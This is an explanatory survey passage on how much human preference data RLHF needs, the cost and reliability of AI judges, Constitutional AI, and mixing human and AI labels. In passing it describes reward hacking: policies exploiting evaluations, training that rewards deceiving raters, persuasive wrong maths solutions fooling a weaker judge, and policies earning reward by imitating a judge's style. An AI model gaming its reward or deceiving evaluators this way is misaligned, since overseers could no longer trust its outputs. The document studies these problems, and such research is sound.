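More data helps little because a model's gains grow logarithmically with the amount of data. Similarly, the tallest of 2,000 randomly chosen people is usually only slightly taller than the tallest of 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get close to these limits by running a tournament. Raters compare every pair among about √(2M) answers once, which uses up to M comparisons and ranks all the answers. For large datasets and budgets, the policy can achieve at least about 70% of the upper limit. If raters sometimes choose the worse answer, the developer can rank answers by the share of comparisons each one won, because the mistakes average out in a large enough tournament.

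The law also implies that the KL budget K should grow with log M, so when the data doubles, the developer can raise K by log 2, or about 0.69. A smaller increase misses some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 English prompts from Arena's visitors and had a small Qwen model write 600 answers to each. They split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, for 300,000 comparisons in total, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to pick the winner of each pair.

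The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested the models on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each amount of data, they tried best-of-N with many values of N and recorded the highest real quality reached, as scored by the 70-billion-parameter model. They repeated the test with tilting, an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which makes high-scoring answers more likely instead of always choosing the top one.

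A separate set of runs used noisy labels, drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the worse answer sometimes won. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The table shows how well four formulas fitted some of the results, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Reward model and labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
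| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger models with clean labels, but couldn't separate the formulas for the smallest model. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, and each fit used only ten points.

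Nobody has tested the law on human judgements. Random noise is milder than human error because it doesn't reproduce the mistakes that raters share, such as trusting a confident tone. The researchers also found the best value of N by looking at real quality, which a developer can't observe as easily.

### The price of the next doubling

On its own, the leading term √log M gives a rough idea of how much a model gains from more comparisons. The hours in the next table are based on ten minutes per comparison, the average for WebGPT's raters.

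| Comparisons | Hours of rating | Gain, relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 1.17 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 1.31 |
| 300,000 | 50,000 | 1.40 |
| 600,000 | 100,000 | 1.44 |

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the gain by about 1.4. At ten minutes each, 300,000 comparisons take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a year, and cost $750,000 at $15 an hour before a vendor's margin. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons costs another $750,000 and adds less than 3% to the gain. If raters needed only one minute per comparison, the hours would fall to a tenth, but doubling the data would still add less than 3%.

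These ratios probably understate the gain from early comparisons. The leading term ignores p, the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the full data limit rises by a factor of about 1.8 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the next doubling adds 4%. The fits also included a free constant, which changes the ratios. The leading term predicts a respectable gain from 600 comparisons, although Gao and colleagues' reward models had learned almost nothing at that point. The term is therefore more useful for estimating the gain from adding to a large dataset than from starting one.

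By the leading term, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would bring only 6% more than 300,000. But the law describes a single starting policy, and Meta collected its data in rounds on newer models. Gao and colleagues estimated what such rounds are worth. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of

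β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which requires each new reward model to be about as good as the one it replaces. If that holds, a developer may gain more by buying the next 300,000 comparisons after the model has improved than by buying them now.

### More prompts or more answers

Aouad and colleagues increased M by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. Their results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer kept buying comparisons on the same prompts.

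In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for mathematics on up to 11,000 questions, with 5 to 40 solutions to each. For datasets of the same size, using more questions consistently worked better than using more solutions per question. The labels recorded whether each solution was correct, so they did not depend on raters' preferences.

A reward model trained on the individual steps of maths solutions was better than an ordinary one at picking correct answers to maths problems, but its results on science questions and programming were mixed. The benefit of feedback on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another, so a developer whose model is weak at programming would probably do better to buy feedback on programming, even if more feedback on maths would be cheaper.

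Adding more prompts helped the policy itself much less. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning step. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but results on maths and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Bigger policies also gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

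Adding prompts can make the policy worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance. The study suggests that good prompts are scarce, so a larger collection contains more poor ones. The Skywork reward model team likewise found that adding uncurated comparisons helped little, and WorldPM's forum votes improved some abilities but not others.

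### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Many comparisons give a reward model almost no information. If a prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." is useless, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which answer is right. Active selection uses what the model has learned so far to decide which pair a rater should judge next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that the developer can choose raters in the same way, since some are more reliable than others. Aouad and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this kind of adaptive collection.

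The most optimistic result comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached 100 small networks to a reward model, and each network made its own prediction. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the system requested a judgement on the pair for which the 100 predictions varied most. It updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 judgements. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, this method performed as well as ordinary RLHF did with 200,000.

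Active selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in comparisons. Ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons on the starting policy's answers, and constant updating alone did much better. The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction, with a million comparisons matching a billion, but this extrapolates the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested.

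In the experiment, a reward model trained on human feedback made all the choices and also judged the results. Human raters would make the method harder to run. If 64 raters worked in parallel at ten minutes per comparison, 20,000 comparisons would take about 52 hours of rating. But the raters would have to wait for the slowest one to finish, and for the models to update, before starting the next batch.

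It's also unclear which pairs of answers are best to label. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open models answer each prompt, used various methods to choose one pair of answers per prompt, and asked an AI judge to label it. They used each method's dataset to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a reward model. The gains below are on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences under 0.008 for fine-tuning, or under 0.02 for reward models, as too small to count.

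| Method of choosing the pair | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| One answer that looks good and one that looks bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a tiny model's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

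For fine-tuning, choosing the most uncertain pairs, which is close to what Asghari and colleagues did, worked worse than choosing at random. Pairs with a wide gap in quality worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat 60,000 random pairs for fine-tuning. Reward models needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset without active selection, so the number of comparisons saved depends heavily on how the developer will use them.

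The method in the last row of the table requires no judgements because it always treats the large model's answer as better, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. But much of its advantage came from a single test, it did badly with two other training algorithms, and it was by far the worst method for reward models.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The experiments used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters and updated the data as the policy changed. The selection method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted gap in reward. Models trained on this data did not consistently win more often than models trained on randomly chosen data, and each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long.

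Oh and colleagues suspect that a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn a lot from random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues chose from 30 models of very different quality, so they had more to gain from avoiding bad pairs. This doesn't explain Asghari and colleagues' success, since they also used only the policy's own answers. Their separate reward model, which explicitly estimated uncertainty, may explain it. They had tried updating the policy without a reward model and found the results uncompetitive.

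Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes ruined its general abilities, lowering its average score on standard tests by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With active selection, the score barely changed. Win rates alone can miss such losses, since with the weakest judge some policies won over 90% of their comparisons but lost more than 10 points on the standard tests.

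None of these three studies used new human judgements, and the results may differ with human raters. A pair with an uncertain outcome may be one that raters disagree on, in which case the developer pays for the hardest judgements and gets the least reliable labels. Pairs with a wide gap are easier to judge, but a reward model trained only on those may not learn to tell a good answer from a very good one.

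### Will alignment need much data or little?

This section has so far covered how much feedback improves an average answer. In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT and the 2022 study of over-optimization, asks whether developers will eventually need a great deal of alignment data or very little. Alignment data is the feedback developers use to make an AI system act as people intend. The amount they will need matters because it determines how they should prevent mistakes.

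Training rewards good behaviour if the data correctly favours it over bad behaviour. Researchers worry most about errors on tasks too hard for people to judge, because such errors reward models for deceiving the raters and become more common as models improve. Hilton argues that ordinary mistakes could be just as disastrous, since even a perfect method would fail if the people supplying the judgements carried it out badly.

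If alignment needs a lot of data, researchers will have to delegate most of the work. They'll need to decide whom to trust with which tasks, guard against people who insert errors on purpose, reward careful work, and provide clear training materials and rating software. If alignment needs only a little data, experts can examine every item, and developers may even involve the public in choosing each one.

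There are good reasons to expect a small amount of human feedback to be enough. Larger models learn more from each example. Perhaps only the last few rounds of training need excellent data. A model might also do most of the reasoning itself about what is good for people. A very capable model might already understand the instruction to do what its users intend, so the data would only have to make it adopt this as its goal.

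However, reinforcement learning uses data inefficiently because a reward carries little information. Systems trained from scratch have needed tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to master simple video games. A model that knows exactly how people will evaluate it might also exploit the evaluation, so developers may prefer methods that rely on more human judgements. As models take on more specialised work, people will also have more to specify about how to do it.

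In the comments, one reader proposed aiming for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback to keep the cost of alignment low. Hilton replied that recent projects had already used thousands of hours. WebGPT alone required about 5,100 hours for its comparisons and example answers. He also thought developers would probably accept spending more than 1% of total training costs on alignment, because people don't want to die.

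Other readers objected to treating alignment as a matter of data quality. One argued that a real solution has to work with data people can obtain. Another pointed out that many policies can fit the same data perfectly and still behave differently in new situations. Hilton agreed that good data doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside the training examples, but maintained that any method would need good data.

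The scaling law can't settle whether many quick judgements are better than fewer careful ones, because it describes average quality, not rare, serious failures. But it suggests that collecting fewer comparisons and checking them carefully may sacrifice less of the gain than it seems. The same 50,000 hours spread over 3,000 comparisons instead of 300,000 would allow almost 17 hours for each, enough for several specialists to judge it separately and discuss their differences. According to the scaling law's leading term, the smaller dataset would still provide about 80% of the gain. A developer can also use quick judgements for most of the training and save the carefully checked ones for the final rounds.

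## AI feedback in place of human raters

Human comparisons are expensive, and each doubling of the data improves a model less than the last. Developers can instead use an AI model, called a judge, to make the comparisons. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at $1 or more, and the price of one from a leading AI model at less than one cent. At those prices, 300,000 comparisons would cost at least $300,000 with human raters and under $3,000 with a judge.

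### From two answers to a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023), a study of summaries and chatbot replies, explains the basic procedure. The judge, a language model, receives a text, two possible summaries numbered 1 and 2, and instructions that describe a good summary, much as a manual for human raters would. The judge first writes a short explanation of which summary is better. The researchers then add "Preferred Summary=" and read the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next word.

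The AI judge compares the summaries again in the opposite order, because judges often favour the summary in a particular position. If the judge gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second, the label is the average, 60%. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used a stricter rule and recorded a tie whenever the preference flipped with the order.

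A human rater's click usually records only the winner, while this label also records how sure the judge was. The reward model can train on it with a loss that counts both outcomes:

loss = −0.6 × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.4 × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is smallest when A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. If the label recorded only that A won, training on this pair would keep pushing the scores apart.

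The judge's prompt affects how often it agrees with human raters. On summaries, asking the judge to explain its reasoning before answering raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to a more detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Detecting this drop required human comparisons to test against.

A judge can also supply the reward directly, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues asked the judge to score each answer from 1 to 10, averaged the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and rescaled the result. If the judge gives 7 and 8 equal chances, the answer scores 7.5 before rescaling. This method avoids relying on a reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy changes. But the judge has to read every answer the policy writes during training, so the researchers used a small one to save computing. People preferred the resulting summaries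 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from a judge of the same size.

Judges tend to be better at comparing answers than at scoring them. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on the same preference data. One output a number, and the other wrote out its reasoning and named the better answer. The reasoning model was much better at picking the better answer, but most of this advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning.

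The usual way to get a reward from such a judge is to take the probability that it prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. But after writing out its reasoning, the judge is often almost certain, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and no longer separate a good answer from a very good one. Wang and colleagues instead had the judge compare the policy's answers with one another, and rewarded each answer for the number of comparisons it won. Switching from the probability method to this one raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to 41.3%, and on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 52.9% to 57.3%. The gain on MMLU-Redux is harder to explain by a judge's stylistic preferences.

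### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply it in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it points out the invasion of privacy. They next ask for a rewrite, which advises against hacking. The model critiques and rewrites its answer four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewrites.

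In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model sees both answers, along with a principle picked at random from another list of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two answers become labels for training a reward model, which is then used for reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

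When the AI judge reasoned before choosing, it nearly always assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Training for too long still caused over-optimization. Some models became too harsh, or ended most replies to harmful prompts with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

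People did a lot of the work in this project, even though a model made all the judgements of harm used in training.

| What people supplied | Amount |
|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for rewriting answers, 16 for comparing them |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 |
| Comparisons of helpfulness, for training | 135,296 |
| Comparisons for testing possible judges | 438 |
| Comparisons for testing the finished models | 18,409 |

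Models generated another 140,335 harmful prompts and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The model that criticised and rewrote the answers had learned to follow instructions through RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged models trained on AI labels of harm less harmful, at the same level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. But the test put human feedback at a disadvantage. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the models trained on human feedback learned from those labels. The researchers later decided that an assistant should explain its refusals, and they told the people testing the models to prefer explanations. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the change in standards rather than the source of the labels.

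One advantage of AI feedback is that a developer who changes a principle can generate new labels straight away, whereas changing the instructions for human raters means paying them to redo the comparisons.

Someone still has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc for research and thought that a larger group should redevelop them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that such principles are specific enough to encode at least some of their designers' preferences. But a reader can inspect 16 principles and object to one, which is hardly possible with 100,000 comparisons. According to Lambert, Anthropic still trains Claude models with Constitutional AI, has updated the constitution, and has experimented with principles written by outside groups.

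### The 2023 test of RLHF against RLAIF

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison of human and AI feedback. They had PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, judge pairs of answers that people had already judged. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small version of PaLM 2. Human evaluators ranked the results and could not declare ties.

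| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table was statistically significant. For harmful requests, evaluators rated 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

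Both methods also made summaries longer. Correcting for length lowered the win rates against the starting model to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF, so the two remained close.

The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's prices, with each pair judged in both orders, and the human figure on Google Cloud's rates for human annotation. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators.

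The reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices better than the one trained on AI labels. On summaries, it matched 79.3% of held-out human judgements, compared with 74.2% for the AI-trained model. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 76.0% against 67.8%. The human-trained model had an advantage because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. It may have partly learned those raters' habits, which wouldn't necessarily please new evaluators. In any case, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy it produced.

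Larger judges agreed with people more often. The largest version of PaLM 2 matched human choices on 78.0% of summaries and the smallest on 62.7%. Yet training with the smallest judge, which was the same size as the policy, produced summaries that people preferred to the starting model's 68% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge that scored answers directly was the same model as the starting policy, and the trained version won 66% of comparisons with the starting policy. A model can evidently recognise some improvements that it doesn't reliably produce.

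These results are good evidence that AI labels could replace ordinary crowdworkers' labels for summarising Reddit posts and for simple conversations. They provide little evidence about work that requires expert knowledge. Lee and colleagues thought that human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Newer comparisons

The evidence since 2025 is more mixed, and much of it relies on AI models to judge the results. Lambert knows of no study focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks.

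The result most favourable to AI labels comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained a very small model, with as few as 125 million parameters, on 30% of a set of human comparisons. It then labelled the remaining pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train a larger model. They gave each label a weight based on the gap between the small model's scores for the two answers:

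weight = 2 × [σ(score gap) − 0.5]

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so training depends mostly on pairs where the small model clearly favored one response. The larger model did better with these weighted labels than with human labels, even when the small model was trained on only 20% of the human comparisons. Without the weights, the small model's labels worked better than human labels on Anthropic's harmlessness data, but not on its helpfulness data.

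Afzali and colleagues measured success with a reward model instead of human evaluators and ran each experiment once. Their small annotator is closer to a reward model than to a judge following written principles. All its information about preferences in this data came from at least roughly 34,000 human comparisons. A plausible explanation for the result is that the annotator averaged out some of the raters' carelessness. The experiment therefore supports buying fewer human comparisons but not eliminating them.

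AI feedback did clearly worse in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a study of users' complaints. Models improved answers with and without access to the user's feedback. The versions written without it fixed fewer of the problems users had raised, but the AI judge preferred them in most settings. Training with this judge would reward the policy for ignoring what its users had asked for. However, the judge in Jin and colleagues' experiment did favour models trained on rewrites guided by complaints.

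*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, also reports that RLAIF made answers less correct in some earlier work. It cites another study in which training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers could beat the full RLAIF process. If the judge is much more capable than the policy, some of the gain credited to AI feedback may come from the judge's greater knowledge, which the policy could have gained by training on answers the judge wrote.

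### Style, order and length

AI judges often overrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings that various models gave their own answers with the ratings other judges gave the same answers. On Arena Hard, the bias ranged from −38% (too strict) to +90% (too generous). Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't solve this, because a large model may still favour its own style. In training, a policy can then earn reward by sounding like the judge.

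Sensitivity to order is easier to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest judge nearly always picked the first summary, while the smaller ones nearly always picked the second. Averaging the two orders removes most of the bias, but the smallest judge's labels would still give little information about which summary was better for more than half of the pairs.

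The evidence on length is less consistent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured wordy answers. But Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers that GPT-3.5 preferred and those it rejected. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training with AI feedback lengthened the average summary from 132 characters to 164, and training with human feedback lengthened it almost as much, to 161.

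### One mistake in a million labels

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has more noise but less bias than AI data. Suppose that in 15% of pairs, a false answer sounds more confident than the true one. Suppose also that human raters are right 75% of the time on every kind of pair, while an AI judge is highly accurate on ordinary pairs but usually chooses the false answer when it sounds more confident.

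| | Human raters | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary pairs (85% of the data) | 75% | 98% |
| Right on confident falsehoods (15%) | 75% | 10% |
| **Right overall** | **75%** | **85%** |

The AI judge's labels are more accurate overall, so a developer who checked only the average would choose them. But on the confident falsehoods, the human labels favour the true answer by three to one, while the AI labels favour the false one by nine to one. A reward model trained on enough human labels therefore learns to prefer the true answer in these cases, whereas training on AI labels teaches it to prefer the false one, and adding more AI labels reinforces the error.

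Hosking and colleagues showed that a confident tone also misleads human raters, so averaging ratings from many people removes only part of their error. The question is whether a developer can get the same benefit by combining several different AI judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families. Each had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between their errors:

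effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would be right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but were wrong on 9.1% of those. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, the panel was again equivalent to about two independent votes.

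Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer. If most people make the same mistake, it counts as correct, and any judge that avoids it scores worse.

Exam questions are a better test of shared errors because their answers don't depend on a vote. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't show which one to trust.

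Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. A different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model specialised for such judgements. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from similar training and how much from unwritten grading conventions that the human raters followed. Writing those conventions into the rubric would remove the second cause.

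### Human and AI feedback compared

The table describes typical cases. A careful expert and a hurried crowdworker differ as much as a large judge and a small one.

| | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 or more per comparison, and much more for experts | Under $0.01 per comparison |
| Speed | Seconds to many minutes each, plus weeks of recruiting and instruction | Usually seconds each, with thousands running at once |
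| Consistency | Two people often agree on 60% to 80% of comparisons | Mostly repeatable, but sensitive to the prompt and the order of answers |
| Range of views | As wide as the group of people hired | Narrow, even across several companies' models |
| Expertise | Deep in a professional's own field | Broad, but unreliable where the policy knows more than the judge |
| Typical failure | Carelessness, fatigue and trust in a confident tone | The same bias in every label |

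Consistency depends on the kind of question as well as the judge. Bansal and colleagues asked people and GPT-3.5 to score answers separately and also to compare them in pairs. The scores implied a different result from the direct comparison 58% of the time for people and 59.4% of the time for the model. These figures include cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, so not every disagreement is a reversal. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result illustrates that a judge can give the same answer whenever a question is repeated and still contradict itself when the question is asked in a different form.

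### Do people still need to label data?

Some people expect human labels to matter only at the margin, because AI judges keep getting cheaper and better while human wages don't fall as models improve. In 2024, Interconnects described AI labelling as having gone from barely functional with GPT-3.5 to stable with GPT-4, and reported that the best models had become more reliable than people at writing example answers on all but the most niche topics. If a judge's label works as well as a crowdworker's on ordinary requests, it makes little sense to pay a hundred times more for the crowdworker's. People could write the principles, check the judge and label only the cases that are hard for it.

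The opposing view is that AI feedback recycles past human judgement. An AI judge learned what a good answer looks like from text that people wrote and, usually, from comparisons that people made, so its verdicts predict what people like them would choose. When users want something new, or social attitudes change, predictions based on the old data may be wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that mixing a few human comparisons into a large set of AI labels doesn't generally correct the judge's bias and may even reinforce it.

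An AI judge can do more than recycle human feedback. Lee and colleagues' policy improved using its own judgements, and a judge can apply a written principle to millions of cases that no person has seen. But critics are right that a judge doesn't decide what the standard should be. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, and a judge trained to imitate them would have done the same. The standard changed because researchers decided that an assistant should explain its refusals.

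The number of human labels is a poor measure of human influence. In Constitutional AI, 16 sentences guided 182,831 comparisons. If developers need fewer raters, more power goes to whoever writes those sentences. An AI judge might accurately predict how most Brazilians would want a chatbot to answer a question about grief, but Brazilians would still have no say in how it answers.

Companies' behaviour suggests that human data still has value beyond these principles. Lambert reports that many in the industry see it as a major technical advantage, although nobody has published a study of exactly what it adds to commercial products. He recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

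### Where automatic checks replace both

Training with a verifiable reward needs neither a human rater nor an AI judge. Such rewards cost very little and don't depend on anyone's taste.

Verifiable rewards also keep working when the policy becomes more capable than its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment on competition-style maths problems with a judge that stays fixed during training. The judge is initially about as good at the problems as the policy, but the policy soon overtakes it. The judge then has to assess solutions to problems it may not be able to solve, and a persuasive wrong solution can earn a reward. Comparing the final number with the known answer doesn't get harder as the policy improves, so the researchers used the verifiable reward as the upper benchmark for their AI feedback.

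People still have to supply the problems, the reference answers and the tests, or check the ones that models write. A verifiable reward also covers only what the check measures, so code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain.

Many requests can be checked automatically only in part. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. A program can count the artefacts, and a database could confirm their dates. But the curator also wants descriptions that convey intrigue, and only a person or a judge model can assess that.

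## Dividing the work between people and AI

AI judges are cheap and often make different mistakes from people, so combining the two may give better data than either alone. Developers can send only some items to people, have people check a sample that guides AI labelling, or give human raters an AI assistant.

### Sending people the hard items

The simplest rule is to send an item to people when the AI judge is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged the accuracy of each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited on Prolific.

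However, on the 280 sentences (14.6% of the total) where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off based on how well it worked on these.

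In *RLTHF*, a Microsoft study, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find the labels that people should check. GPT-4o labelled every comparison in a dataset, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels, then used it to score the same pairs. If GPT-4o preferred answer A to answer B and the reward model scores A far above B, the label fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other choices. If A scores about the same as B, or lower, the label is suspect.

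The researchers sorted the pairs by this gap in scores. They reversed the labels that contradicted the pattern most strongly, without human review, and used human labels for the next most suspect group. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, and repeated the process. To save effort, they did this on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the full dataset.

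People supplied 6% of the labels for Anthropic's 2022 dialogues and 7% for a set of Reddit summaries. The researchers then trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO) and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
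| GPT-4o, plus human labels for suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At $1 per human label and one cent per AI label, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $7,000 with 6% human labels and $100,000 with only human labels. The mixture may have performed better than the all-human data because the final reward model smoothed out some of the raters' mistakes.

These results call for caution. The human labels were already in the datasets, so the method has not been tested with new raters who label only the difficult cases, and the win rates came from an AI judge. The reward model for summaries also matched 88.0% of held-out human choices, compared with 79.3% for the one that Lee and colleagues trained entirely on human labels, so the test pairs were probably easier or cleaner than usual.

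Adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset has little effect if thousands of uncorrected AI labels contradict them. In the study, a reward model trained without human labels reached 75.7% accuracy after five rounds on the dialogues. Adding human labels alone raised this only to 75.8%. Accuracy reached 87.7% when the researchers also removed doubtful AI labels and repeated each human label several times in the training data.

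Hybrid Preferences, a method from Miranda and colleagues, evaluates the dataset as a whole instead of searching for wrong labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) explains that the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses these predictions to decide who labels what. One mixture might give people the medical questions and the AI everything else. This approach makes sense because correcting a label is only worth the money if it improves the reward model. But the experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, and did not test whether the benefit extends to DPO or reinforcement learning.

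### Why routing often gains so little

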